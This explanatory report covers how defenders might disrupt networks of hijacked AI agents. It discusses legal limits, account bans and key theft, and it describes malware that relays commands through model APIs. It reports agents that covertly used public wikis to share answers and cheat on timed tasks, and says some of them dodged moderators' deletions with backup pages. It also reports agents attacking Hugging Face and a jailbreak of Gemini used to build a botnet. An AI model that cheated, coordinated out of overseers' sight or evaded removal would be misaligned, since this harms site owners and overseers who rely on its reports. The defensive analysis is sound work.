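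The victims' accounts would be harder to deal with. An owner who loses access to a hijacked agent may also lose a customer-service system or a half-finished project. The reason for not warning botnet operators does not apply to these owners, so a judge could let them object first. But a hijacked agent that manages its owner's email could read the notice and pass it to the attacker. A court might reasonably order the provider to suspend the agents briefly and contact the owners by another route, then hold a hearing soon afterwards. If the attacker only stole a key, revoking it would do less damage than closing the whole account.

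An order requiring a model provider to insert a stop message would go further than the Coreflood order. In 2011 the government answered infected computers from substitute servers at addresses the criminals had used, and no company had to change its product. A model provider would have to find the affected requests among its customers' conversations and add the government's words to them. In 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's phone. Apple objected, and the FBI unlocked the phone another way before the court settled the dispute. The case left open how far a judge can make a technology company build something new, and no court has considered a stop message from a model provider.

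The judge would also need evidence that the message would work. Coreflood's stop command had one known effect on one program, whereas agents are much less predictable. If defenders tested the message on copies of the affected agents, they could at least give the judge an error rate. It would be better for the provider to block the attacker's requests, because that would not depend on the agent following the message.

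### Corrective instructions and the law against hacking

Defenders who control a page that hijacked agents read may want to post the stop message themselves. In the United States, whether this is legal would depend mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. One part of the law prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. Another prohibits knowingly sending a program or command and thereby intentionally causing damage without authorisation. The law defines damage broadly, as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system.

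| What the defender posts | Argument that it is lawful | Argument that it is not |
|---|---|---|
| A notice that the page is unsafe, with no instructions | The agent came to the page and received public information. | Weak, because the defender changes nothing on the owner's computer |
| A request that the agent warn its owner | The owner would probably want the warning, and the agent can deliver it through its normal tools. | The defender is directing somebody else's software without permission. |
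| An instruction to delete the planted text | Removing an attacker's text restores the system. | The agent may delete the wrong text, and the owner never agreed to any change. |
| An instruction to send logs to the defender | The logs could help identify victims. | The defender obtains private information from the owner's computer. |

The notice is the safest option and the request for logs is the riskiest. The risk of the two in between depends on what an owner authorises by letting an agent read public pages. A defender could argue that the owner has invited the agent to act on what it finds, but a court would probably want a narrower rule, because the same argument would excuse an attacker who posts malicious instructions. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court treated authorisation as a question of whether a person may enter a computer or a particular area of it. This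 test fits poorly here because the defender never logs in and the owner's own agent carries out the instruction.

No court is known to have ruled on whether sending a corrective instruction to somebody else's agent is unauthorised access. A defender's good intentions might persuade prosecutors not to bring charges, but the defender would still be acting without the owner's permission. Private defenders can reduce the risk by getting written consent, as the US government did before uninstalling the Coreflood malware, or by asking a court first. Police have more protection because the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act exempts lawfully authorised investigative and protective work by law enforcement agencies. They may still need a warrant if the instruction amounts to a search or seizure.

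The amended Rule 41 might provide that warrant, but an agent network might not meet its conditions. Prosecutors would have to show that the attacker had damaged the computers. Planting lines in an agent's standing instructions plausibly counts as damage because it impairs the system's integrity, but a single bad web page that the agent reads and forgets may not. The computers must also be in at least five districts. Thousands of business agents could fail this condition by running in one data centre, though an ordinary warrant from the local court might then be enough. Personal assistants such as OpenClaw look much more like the botnets that the department wanted the change to cover.

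### Model providers in other countries

CLOSEDQUORUM, the password-stealing program that lets several commercial models vote on its next step, shows the jurisdiction problem. Its four models come from Google, a French company and two Chinese companies. A US court could order Google to act but would normally have no direct power over a foreign company with no business in the United States. American investigators would have to ask the other governments or companies for help.

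Coordinating seizures across countries can work well. During the Coreflood operation, Estonia seized several older command servers at the request of the United States. For the Sality takedown, the U.S. Department of Justice and its partners seized domains in the United States while authorities in Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania acted against others hosted in Europe. Parts of NetNut, however, kept running in European data centres after an operation that did not reach every country at once. Delay could matter more with model providers, since a program that can query several companies may switch to one that has not acted yet.

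Waledac's domains also came from Chinese registrars, but Microsoft did not need the registrars' cooperation because Verisign controlled .com from Virginia. The same method could work against some foreign models. DeepSeek's API, for example, has a .com address, so an American court could in theory order Verisign to disable it, or order American internet providers to block it, as in the ZeroAccess case. Either order would cut off lawful users along with the attacker. No-IP's customers lost service because of a technical error, but this outage would be an expected result of the order.

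## Cutting off accounts at model providers

A model provider can usually close an attacker's account under its terms of service, without a court order. How much the attacker loses depends on what the account was for.

Attackers can use commercial model APIs in two ways. Some use the API as a relay, where the operator leaves orders in an account and infected machines collect them. The model itself may do nothing. Others rely on the model's reasoning. Their program or agent sends the model a description of its situation, and the model returns the next step. When the provider closes a relay account, the machines are cut off from their operator, as they would be if a command server were seized. Closing an account that supplies the reasoning stops the agent until it gets access to another model.

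### Orders relayed through an OpenAI account

In July 2025 Microsoft's incident response team investigated an intrusion in which the attackers had already spent several months inside the victim's network, apparently for espionage. The team found a backdoor, a program that gives an attacker lasting access to a computer. Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025) explains how this backdoor got its orders through OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building custom AI assistants. The attackers used the service as a mailbox:

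1. The backdoor connected with an API key from its own configuration and checked whether the account already had a record for the infected computer. If not, it created one.
2. It downloaded the account's list of assistants. The description of each one contained "SLEEP", "Payload" or "Result".
3. "SLEEP" meant that the backdoor should wait. "Payload" meant that a message contained an order, so the backdoor fetched the message, deleted it along with the assistant, decrypted the order and ran it.
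4. It encrypted the output, posted it as a new message and created an assistant marked "Result" to let the operator know.

OpenAI's review found that the account had made only limited API calls and had not used the company's models, so a filter for malicious prompts would have had nothing to check. Encryption also hid the orders from anyone who opened the messages. A provider might still have noticed the odd pattern of assistants that were created and deleted without ever answering a question.

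Microsoft gave its findings to OpenAI, which disabled one API key and the account behind it. OpenAI was also due to retire the Assistants API in August 2026. The attackers could not have used the disabled channel to send the backdoor a new key. But the victim still had to remove the backdoor from the infected computers, along with the scripts the attackers had planted on internal servers to run their commands.

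The discovery came from the victim's network, not OpenAI's logs. Microsoft published a search that lists which programs on a company's computers contact OpenAI's API and on how many days. An unfamiliar program is easier to spot in that list than in logs covering all of OpenAI's customers.

*RatGPT* (Beckerich, Plein and Coronado, 2023) demonstrated a relay of this kind two years earlier, using ChatGPT to carry messages between a victim's computer and an attacker's web server. A program on the computer asked ChatGPT for the news on the attacker's site. A browsing plug-in opened the page and returned its text, which contained a command. To send data back, the program asked ChatGPT about a web address with the data added to the end. On the victim's network, the exchange appeared only as traffic to ChatGPT.

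RatGPT was unreliable because it depended on the model's cooperation. ChatGPT also had to write parts of the malware and sometimes left out essential functions. The researchers tried to hide the server's IP address in arithmetic questions, but when they repeatedly asked for a Fibonacci number that should have been 34, ChatGPT answered 47, 38, 39 and 21. Questions about historical dates worked better.

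ChatGPT caused further problems. OpenAI switched off its built-in browsing feature during the project, some plug-ins disappeared or stopped working, and tests to block bots became harder to pass. The program also used part of a limited message allowance each time it checked for new commands, and it had used six messages before it ran the first one. SesameOp avoided most of these problems by using a paid developer service and not using the model.

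### Malware that needs a model to act

PROMPTSPY, an Android backdoor that the security firm ESET discovered, depends on a model's reasoning. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes how the malware sends Gemini a goal and a description of everything on the phone's screen. Gemini returns an action, such as a tap or a swipe, and where to perform it, and the malware carries it out.

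Cancelling PROMPTSPY's Gemini key stops the part of the malware that relies on Gemini, but the operator can send a new key over a separate command channel without reinstalling the malware. Defenders have to cut that channel as well, or keep cancelling keys. Google disabled the assets linked to the operation. CLOSEDQUORUM, which lets several models vote, has no command server to supply new keys, but several companies would have to cancel its existing keys.

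A victim's employer can also block the connection to the model. Oesch and colleagues point out that a remote API is a weak point for malware because an ordinary network blocklist can block access to it. This works well at a company that doesn't use the model, but a company whose employees use it every day would have to block individual programs or keys.

### How a provider cuts off an attacker

Cutting off accounts starts with usage logs. Oesch and colleagues recommend recording prompts, responses, user identifiers, times and session details. They would raise an alert for activity at unusual hours or volumes, prompts used to scout out a network, and excessive requests to write scripts.

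Stolen keys make detection harder because the attacker's requests are mixed with the owner's. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a hacktivist who collected keys that developers had accidentally published, then rotated among them to blend in. The hacktivist used only stolen keys for a month-long campaign and got into at least 14 of 42 targets, which included European political parties and media organisations.

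Owners don't always notice a stolen key either. *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that thieves took a key from the evaluation organisation METR in March and used $600,000 worth of credits over several weeks before anyone realised. METR was not paying for the credits, which may be why nobody was watching the bill. Other victims get a more obvious warning. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) cites Google's finding that some received more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day.

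A provider that finds one of an attacker's accounts has to look for the others. Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributed to the Chinese company Alibaba, and the traffic quickly moved to a second pool of accounts. Anthropic said Alibaba was trying to copy Claude's abilities, but the operator of an agent network could also keep accounts in reserve. Anthropic now tries to trace fraudulent accounts to an organisation so that it can act against all of that organisation's accounts at once.

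Accounts that share infrastructure may serve different people. Some accounts in the Alibaba case also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because the companies used the same resale networks. Google Threat Intelligence Group recommends using network data to recognise services that pool accounts. This would identify the reseller, but investigators would need other evidence to work out which customer sent each request.

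The provider should preserve evidence before it cancels anything. SesameOp deleted each order after collecting it, so the account's current contents would have revealed little about past attacks. Copying the existing records takes little time. Watching the attacker for longer may expose more accounts but gives the attacker more time to harm victims.

The provider can then close any account the attacker opened. If the attacker stole a key instead, the provider can revoke that key and keep the owner's account open, but anything the owner runs on the key will stop until it is replaced.

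Thieves prepare for their access to be cut off. Anthropic found attackers creating new keys inside victims' cloud accounts to keep access after the victims replaced the stolen ones. Other criminals left malware on victims' devices that stole each new login after a reset. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) describes an intruder who got into a company's cloud account, switched on AI services there and asked for more computing capacity. The provider therefore needs to look for recently created keys and newly enabled services, and the owner should clean the device before storing a new key on it.

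If an agent is compromised by planted instructions, a new key does not help, so the provider would have to suspend it until the owner had removed the instructions.

The warning to the owner should give the times of the suspicious requests, the addresses they came from and what the attacker used the model for. These details can help the owner find the leak. The owner may also need them to show that somebody else was responsible, because the attack appears in the logs under the owner's name.

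Finally, the provider should alert other providers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation. One theft can also expose keys from several companies. In a case Anthropic investigated, a criminal planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated test environment that made it reveal production keys for multiple providers. The criminal then tried similar methods on about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. A provider that discovers such a theft can at least tell the victim to replace every key, even if it has no data-sharing agreement with competitors.

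Warnings can also come from other kinds of company. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes how a lead from WhatsApp started an investigation of a Cambodian fraud group. OpenAI later passed further information to other companies and the authorities.

### Numbers of accounts in the companies' reports

Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It found them through automated safeguards and its own investigators. The analysis included only cases with enough detail for a thorough assessment, so the total number of banned accounts was higher. Google has reported disabling accounts in several campaigns, but the descriptions of PROMPTSPY and of Google's September threat report give no totals.

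| Case | Accounts | What they were for |
|---|---|---|
| SesameOp (OpenAI) | 1 | Relaying orders to infected computers |
| Cyber misuse over one year (Anthropic) | 832 | Various attacks, counting only the well-documented cases |
| Zhipu (Anthropic) | 273 | Copying Claude's reasoning |
| Alibaba, first pool (Anthropic) | Nearly 5,000 | Copying Claude's abilities |
| Moonshot (Anthropic) | 5,380 | Passing customers' requests to Claude and collecting the answers |

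The number of accounts does not reliably show how much harm they did. One account was enough to relay orders in an espionage operation, while Moonshot's thousands of accounts mostly carried requests from people who thought they were using Moonshot's own model. None of these figures is a count of hijacked agents that a provider cut off and returned to their owners, which would be the best evidence for an agent takedown.

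### How many innocent customers a detector would flag

Even an accurate detector can flag many innocent customers if hijacked keys are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider has 10 million active keys and attackers have hijacked 10,000 of them. The detector catches 99% of the hijacked keys and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It would flag 9,900 hijacked keys and 9,990 others, so a flagged key would be slightly more likely to be uncompromised than hijacked.

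In general, if a share *p* of all keys is hijacked, and the detector catches a share *s* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, then the proportion of flagged keys that are hijacked is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). The table applies this formula to variations on the example.

| Hijacked keys among 10 million | Innocent keys wrongly flagged | Hijacked keys caught | Innocent keys flagged | Flagged keys that are really hijacked |
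|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 9,900 | 9,990 | 49.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 990 | 9,999 | 9.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 9,900 | 999 | 90.8% |

Reducing false alarms helps far more here than catching the last 1% of hijacked keys. One way to reduce them is to add a second, independent check. If that check confirmed 90% of the flagged hijacked keys and only 1% of the flagged innocent ones, the provider would be left with 8,910 hijacked keys and about 100 innocent ones, but it would miss another 990 hijacked keys.

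Running the detector every day increases the number of innocent customers it flags. If its errors were independent from day to day, it would flag about 295,000 of them at least once in 30 days. Real errors would probably fall repeatedly on the same unusual customers, such as security researchers whose work resembles an attack. Fewer customers would then be flagged, but the service would be nearly unusable for those who were.

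A provider could match its response to the strength of the evidence. It could ask the account's owner to confirm a suspicious session or limit the API key's spending, and revoke the key immediately only when it finds specific evidence of compromise, such as a sentence from known planted instructions.

The 100 hijacked keys that the detector misses in the original example also matter more in some networks than in others. If infected machines share a relay account, one surviving key may be enough to reach all of them, just as one missed domain was enough to reach machines infected with early versions of Conficker. If each hijacked agent runs on its owner's key, missing 1% of the keys leaves about 1% of the agents running. Attackers who pool stolen keys can move work from cancelled keys to the surviving ones until those reach their spending limits.

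### Whether dependence on models restrains attackers

Rob T. Lee argued that the need for models and computing power would constrain a swarm of agents. He told Sabin this dependence was "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet." An ordinary bot costs its operator almost nothing once it is on a victim's computer.

A botnet operator can limit model costs by having machines check for orders on an ordinary server and call a model only when there is something to decide. Calling a model for every check could be expensive. A machine that checks every five seconds does so 17,280 times a day. At a hypothetical price of a tenth of a cent per call, that would cost about $17 a day for one machine and $1.7 million a day for 100,000.

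Providers also have some control over which models attackers can use. The criminal who attacked about 30 AI companies tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model, and all of them failed. Anthropic found no malicious cyber operations on its most capable models, though it can report only the misuse it has detected.

Stolen keys weaken Lee's argument because the victim pays for the attacker's computing. Pogorelec (2026), in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, reports that criminals sell an autonomous hacking tool that runs on such keys. One service, Jet Night, sells unlimited access to AI models for about $60 a month, and Google believes the service uses stolen keys, according to David.

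Attackers can find many AI keys to steal. Criminals associated with the ShinyHunters extortion group downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. They used one stolen AI key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Some password-stealing programs now search for the settings files of coding assistants, which can contain keys in plain text.

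Attackers can also create their own accounts in bulk. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw a group linked to China try to use a public script that registers premium accounts, passes the phone and anti-robot checks, and immediately cancels the subscriptions. Another group used software that combines Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts behind a single connection, so the group can easily continue when one provider closes an account.

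Buyers cannot depend on this market, however. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole their Anthropic logins. Mitchell reports that Google found the average price of stolen AI accounts more than doubled during 2026. Strong demand could explain the rise, but the higher price also means that access is still scarce enough for criminals to pay more for it.

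Attackers can also change providers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that the company was increasingly finding attackers who appeared to use several models. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence told Sabin that others turned to downloaded models after Claude's safeguards blocked them. Cutting off accounts therefore works best against a large network that needs a particular model continuously, and much less well against an operator who uses any available model for an hour at a time.

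### A botnet in three text files

A Russian-speaking man used Google's command-line agent to build a botnet of eight computers at a dental clinic. TrendAI's *Six Minutes to Compromise* analyses more than 200 of his sessions with Gemini between 19 March and 21 April 2026. He typed requests in Russian, such as asking which machines were online, and Gemini wrote the code, ran the commands and did most of the troubleshooting.

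Gemini also turned the instructions for the old set-up into a short guide. The whole operation fitted into three text files totalling about 5 KB: a statement to the agent that its user was an authorised security tester, instructions for running the botnet, and the steps for moving it to a new server. On 23 March he told Gemini to study the move, and six minutes later the new server was running.

Restoring the botnet took longer than those six minutes. The operator took a break and returned to find that no infected machines had connected. Gemini eventually found that traffic was still going to both the old and new servers and told him to shut down the old one. All the machines were back two hours and 40 minutes after his first instruction, which is still fast for someone who did none of the debugging himself.

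TrendAI concludes that takedowns will have less effect when an attacker can rebuild so quickly. This is plausible when the attacker loses only a server, but the text files cannot make the infected machines find the new one. In this case, the old server was still working and the operator controlled the web address the machines used. If defenders had seized the address as well as the server, he might have had to infect the clinic again.

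Closing the operator's Gemini account would not have disconnected any infected machines, because they contacted an ordinary web server that would have kept running without Gemini. He would have been unable to use Gemini for programming and administration until he opened another account, or he could have given his instruction files to a different agent. TrendAI thinks other capable models would also follow those files, but its evidence comes only from Gemini. A useful takedown would have combined closing the account with action against the server and web address.

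Gemini's safeguards limited the damage. Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* (2026) reports that the man asked for a program that would spread through a network and infect as many machines as possible. Gemini refused, and when he couldn't get around such refusals, he moved on to other tasks. Leaving an account open while the model refuses the most dangerous requests may sometimes restrict an attacker more than closing the account, if closing it sends him to a less cautious model.

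### Agent identifiers and customer checks

One API key can serve dozens of agents as well as ordinary software, so a provider that sees the key being used in an attack may have to stop all of them. If each agent also sent its own identifier with every request, the provider could suspend only the hijacked one. A website under attack could report the identifier to the provider, which would be more useful than an IP address that thousands of agents in a data centre might share.

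The identifier would have to be hard to copy, or a thief would take it along with the API key. The owner's computer could keep a secret signing key in protected hardware and use it to sign each request. A stolen API key would then be useless on another machine. Signing would not detect a hijacked agent, because the agent would sign the attacker's requests as well as its owner's. Once a provider had found the attack by other means, identifiers would help it decide which agent to stop.

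Identifiers also create a privacy problem. If an agent showed the same one to every website, the sites' operators could combine their records and learn that the same person had looked for a new job, a divorce lawyer and a cancer clinic. The agent could instead show each site a different identifier that only the provider could link to the account. The operators would learn less, but the provider would hold a record of which sites each customer's agents had visited, which police might demand or criminals might steal. Deleting the record after a few weeks would reduce that risk but also limit how far back investigators could look.

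Identity checks on customers make it more expensive to open thousands of fake accounts. Anthropic can require customers to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or use from unsupported countries, and it bans those who fail. These checks don't prevent the use of a stolen key, because the rightful owner would pass them.

Criminals have ways around such checks. The group that targeted AI vendors' keys also ran an automated system that opened accounts on exchanges and marketplaces and handled the identity verification. In another scheme, it sent people to fake verification sites that passed their details to the real service. The victims completed a genuine check, and the criminals captured the verified session and the identity documents.

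That scheme also illustrates how checking everyone harms privacy, since each additional check gives criminals another chance to steal documents. People without accepted identity documents would lose access, and dissidents might reasonably refuse to identify themselves. Checking only suspicious accounts spares most customers, but in the invented example the provider would still ask 9,990 innocent people for their documents. Most of them would probably prefer this to losing their service without warning.

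An identity check covers the account holder, who may not be the person writing the requests. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly sent some of their own customers' requests to Claude. The requests Anthropic examined included passwords for a Russian government database and surveillance footage of a person in Chengdu. Verifying the accounts would at best have identified the companies or their resellers, and would not have protected the privacy of people who did not know Anthropic was receiving their data.

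## Removing commands from public websites and shared services

If hijacked agents collect their commands from a public web page, closing the attacker's account at a model provider leaves those commands in place. Someone has to get the page removed, and the person who runs the site may never have heard of the attack.

### Why deletion is slow

In a dead drop, an operator leaves orders on an ordinary public service, such as in a comment, a calendar entry or a wiki page. The operator can write the text from any computer, and the compromised agents load the page from time to time. On a victim's network, these visits look like normal use of a popular site.

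Conventional malware needs commands in a format that its code can decode. An agent can follow plain sentences, so its commands may look like any other writing. The same text can also include where the agent should look next if the page disappears.

Defenders first have to find the page that carries the commands, for example in the logs of a captured agent. Then they have to convince the people who run the site that the text is harmful and that the request is genuine. On a small site, the only person who can delete anything may be a volunteer who rarely logs in. Even after deletion, the text can remain in the page's edit history, in web archives and on sites that copy pages automatically, and the network's operator can post it again within minutes. If the site's owner agrees, defenders can instead keep the page and change its text, making it a kind of sinkhole.

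### Glassworm's four channels

Glassworm was a botnet that infected software developers' computers from at least early 2025. It spread through poisoned software packages and malicious add-ons for code editors, including Cursor and Windsurf, two of the coding assistants that Spira and colleagues hijacked in their experiments. The operators also used stolen logins to insert malicious code into more than 300 GitHub repositories. On 26 May 2026, CrowdStrike cut the botnet off from its operators with help from Google and Shadowserver. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* describes four channels through which the bots got their commands.

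| Channel | What the operators kept there | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Solana, a public blockchain | Addresses of command servers, in the memo fields of transactions | Nobody, because the record is permanent |
| BitTorrent's distributed hash table, a directory spread over its users' computers | Settings for the malware, stored under keys written into its code | No single party |
| Google Calendar | Encoded paths to the command servers, in the titles of events | Google |
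| Rented servers | The malicious programs themselves | The hosting companies |

CrowdStrike and its partners disrupted all four channels at the same time. If they had closed only one, the operators could have used the others to send the bots new addresses. According to CrowdStrike, the infected computers can no longer get orders and now contact an address the company controls. As with Sality, owners can look for that address in their network logs.

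CrowdStrike did not explain how it closed each channel. Google could have deleted the calendar events, and the hosting companies could have switched off the servers. Nobody could have deleted the Solana memos, so the defenders must have made them useless, perhaps by taking over the servers listed in them. The operators would probably respond by posting a new memo with a new address, and CrowdStrike did not say what would prevent this.

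The legal basis is also unclear. CrowdStrike wrote about combining private intelligence with "law enforcement authority" but named no police force, court order or statute. CyberScoop's *CrowdStrike disrupts Glassworm botnet that preyed on open-source supply chain* reports that the company presented the operation as proof that defenders can act without waiting for lengthy judicial processes. Shadowserver's chief executive described it as mostly CrowdStrike's work. Google and the hosting companies could rely on their own terms of service to justify what they removed. Those terms would not cover interference with other people's computers on the BitTorrent network, if the operation involved any.

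Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work against attackers, told CyberScoop that the aim was to force the operators to spend time and money on rebuilding. The operators are probably in Russia, and CrowdStrike did not claim to have stopped them permanently.

An agent network could be harder to cut off in one respect, because the text an agent reads can contain its complete orders. Two of Glassworm's dead drops mainly contained the address of a server for the bots to contact, so defenders could make even a permanent record harmless by taking down the server. If an attacker wrote complete orders into a blockchain, defenders could not delete them or disable them by seizing a server, and would have to stop the agents from reading or obeying the text.

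### Agents on a German wiki

AI agents have already used a public website, DSEWiki, to pass information to one another. Anyone had been able to edit this German-language wiki for software developers since 2001, but people had made only 20 edits in the previous decade. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, 2026) reports about 18,000 posts that AI agents wrote between May and July 2026, most of them on this wiki.

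The agents were working on timed research tasks, and their developer apparently meant them only to read the web. Later groups of agents got the same questions as earlier ones, so they could cheat by using answers on the wiki. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026).

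| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 May | Agents write to DSEWiki for the first time, mostly lists of links. |
| 2 June | A moderator notices the pages and starts deleting them. |
| 16 June | Agents begin to message one another directly and make about 13,000 edits within a week. |
| 19 June | An agent creates a backup page to outlast the deletions. |
| 21 June | Internet addresses linked to OpenAI visit the wiki for the first time. |
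| 22 June | The edits stop. |
| 1–2 July | Agents make a last few edits. |
| 4 September | The researchers publish their findings, and the wiki's host restricts editing. |

News reports give different totals because they count different things. Cornelißen (2026), in *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen*, explains that the 18,000 posts were spread over six wikis, with more than 15,000 on DSEWiki. The dataset that outsiders can check contains 14,666 edits. Chris (2026), in *KI-Agenten entdecken deutsches Wiki als Kommunikationskanal*, mentions more than 3,700 agent identities. The number of agents may have been different, since one agent could use several names.

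The moderator deleted pages by hand every evening, removing at most about 100 a day while the agents added about 400. According to Cornelißen, the agents created about 4,584 pages, compared with the 2,640 that people had written in 25 years. Deleting all the agents' pages at 100 a day would have taken more than six weeks, even if the agents had stopped posting. The agents also replaced the wiki's front page with lists of links nine times, and somebody had to restore it each time.

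The agents also adapted to the deletions. The moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so one agent made a copy of a page with a title beginning with "ZZZ". It left a notice on the original page telling other agents to try the copy "if this page vanishes" (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*). Deleting the newest pages first would have defeated this trick, though the agents might have found another.

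Deleting the pages left most of their text in the wiki's history, which stored every edit longer than 64 characters. Von Arx and colleagues used that history to reconstruct the deleted pages, and agents could presumably have read it too.

Moderation was also too slow. Some of the tasks gave an agent between 13 and 65 seconds to answer a question, and other agents could already have used the day's answers by the time the moderator started work in the evening. An attacker's command likewise has to stay online only until the agents next check the page.

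### Why the posts stopped

The agents stopped editing the wikis on 22 June, after making edits on 26 of the previous 30 days. An address linked to OpenAI had visited for the first time the day before. Von Arx and colleagues concluded that OpenAI's staff had probably discovered the message board and intervened. This is reasonable because almost three weeks of deletions had had no comparable effect. Another 33 addresses linked to OpenAI visited on 26 June, as one would expect if employees were investigating.

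The evidence is still circumstantial. The tasks might have been due to end that day anyway, and the edits in early July suggest some agents either kept running or started later. OpenAI did not say in its public statement when it had learned of the activity. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about it "for weeks" by early September, which could mean since June or only since August.

Deletion alone failed to stop the agents from communicating. It may have made some answers harder to find, but nobody has measured this. If OpenAI did end the activity, it could because it controlled every agent. Hijacked agents belong to many owners, none of whom can switch off the others' agents, and the attacker has no reason to help. The sudden stop is therefore poor evidence that anyone could halt a hostile network in the same way.

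A criminal's dead drop would also be less conspicuous than the agents' posts on DSEWiki. Their first posts on the nearly abandoned site were mostly lists of links, and the moderator noticed them within ten days. An operator who only wanted to send orders might need to change one sentence a day.

### The search for other sites

Removing every post from DSEWiki would still have left messages elsewhere. Within hours of the first report, a German researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, had his own AI agent search the web for odd names and phrases from the published data. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that he and other volunteers traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites. Defenders could use the same method to find copies of an attacker's orders, as long as the copies shared distinctive wording.

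Other investigators reached different totals. Satter and Seetharaman, in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, cite counts of 10, 18 and 23 further sites and note that Reuters could not verify each one. Most of the finds were small, and volunteers could not connect many of them to any company. The agents made close to 30 edits on a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reports that the agents left more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites about a single task involving Iowa cancer statistics.

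The agents seem to have tried whatever sites were available from the beginning. They tried to edit a different public wiki on 11 May, before anyone deleted anything, so their presence on so many sites is not evidence that the deletions drove them there.

Getting all these sites cleaned would have been difficult. Reuters tried to contact the owners of the chemistry wiki, two Polish technology workers' personal websites, several wikis about games and a hobby site about text-editing software. None replied. Helmut Leitner, a retired developer who hosts DSEWiki and five of the other affected wikis, did reply, and said that OpenAI had not contacted him.

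If a site's owner does not answer, defenders can contact its hosting company. The host may be able to remove a single page, but sometimes it can only take the whole site offline. Defenders put more lawful material at risk as they move from the author of a text towards the companies that keep the site online.

### The message board behind the Hugging Face attack

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July used a message board inside a store of software packages that OpenAI hosted for its agents. OpenAI therefore controlled both the agents and the message board, and did not have to persuade an outside host to remove the messages.

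METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) dates the main board to 8 July. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had found it and sent over a thousand messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had used it, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Another board had opened about five hours before the main one, but the agents used it much less.

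OpenAI rebuilt its package server between 4 and 6 July, after heavy use by agents brought it down. Whatever the rebuild removed, new agents had set up a message board there two days later. As on DSEWiki, the messages tailed off when agents stopped running, without anyone having to delete the board first. Many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and METR could not establish why so many ended then.

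Von Arx and colleagues think these were probably different agents from the ones on the wiki. If so, two groups independently turned a shared service into a message board within a few months. A company that removes one such board should expect its next batch of agents to create another unless it also changes what the agents can do.

### What Wikimedia found on its own sites

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its own systems after these reports and published the results on 5 October. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that OpenAI's agents had made edits that readers never saw, as well as "potentially malicious" ones meant to misuse a citation tool. The agents had also tried and failed to misuse Etherpad, a public note-taking tool that the foundation hosts. Some agents, probably OpenAI's, had left notes about their tasks in Etherpad, but the foundation found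 no evidence that agents had used Etherpad or any of its other sites to coordinate.

The edits that the foundation found on Wikipedia were tests hidden from readers and changes to the citation tool's settings, so the site's volunteers never had to deal with a message board on public pages. A busy site is probably a worse hiding place than a dormant one, because volunteers watch for bad edits and would soon notice thousands of strange pages. But the agents may have not set up a message board on Wikipedia simply because they found easier sites first.

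The agents sent Wikimedia millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage of one of its services in May. Muncaster (2026), in *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms*, quotes Wikimedia's technology chief, Selena Deckelmann, on "the difficulty and effort involved in investigating and attributing this activity". Wikimedia has a security team for such work, unlike the owner of a school chemistry wiki.

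### How one surviving copy can defeat a removal

Suppose an attacker puts the same orders on 20 sites, and defenders have a 95% chance of getting each copy removed before the agents next check. If the sites act independently, the chance that all the copies are gone in time is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. In general, the chance of getting all *n* copies removed is *p*ⁿ, where *p* is the chance for each copy.

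| Copies | Chance that all are gone if each removal succeeds 95% of the time | Chance that all are gone if each removal succeeds 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% |

To have a 95% chance of removing all 20 copies, defenders would need about a 99.7% chance of removing each one. If even one owner never responds, the chance of removing them all is zero.

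The damage from a surviving copy depends on how many agents have its address. Suppose commands are posted at 20 addresses and defenders remove all but one copy. If every agent has the full list, the remaining copy can still reach the whole network. If each agent has only one address, picked at random, about 5% of agents will still get their orders on average. With three independent random picks per agent, the figure is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Defenders can examine captured agents to learn how many addresses each one has, and so judge whether removing most of the copies is worth the effort.

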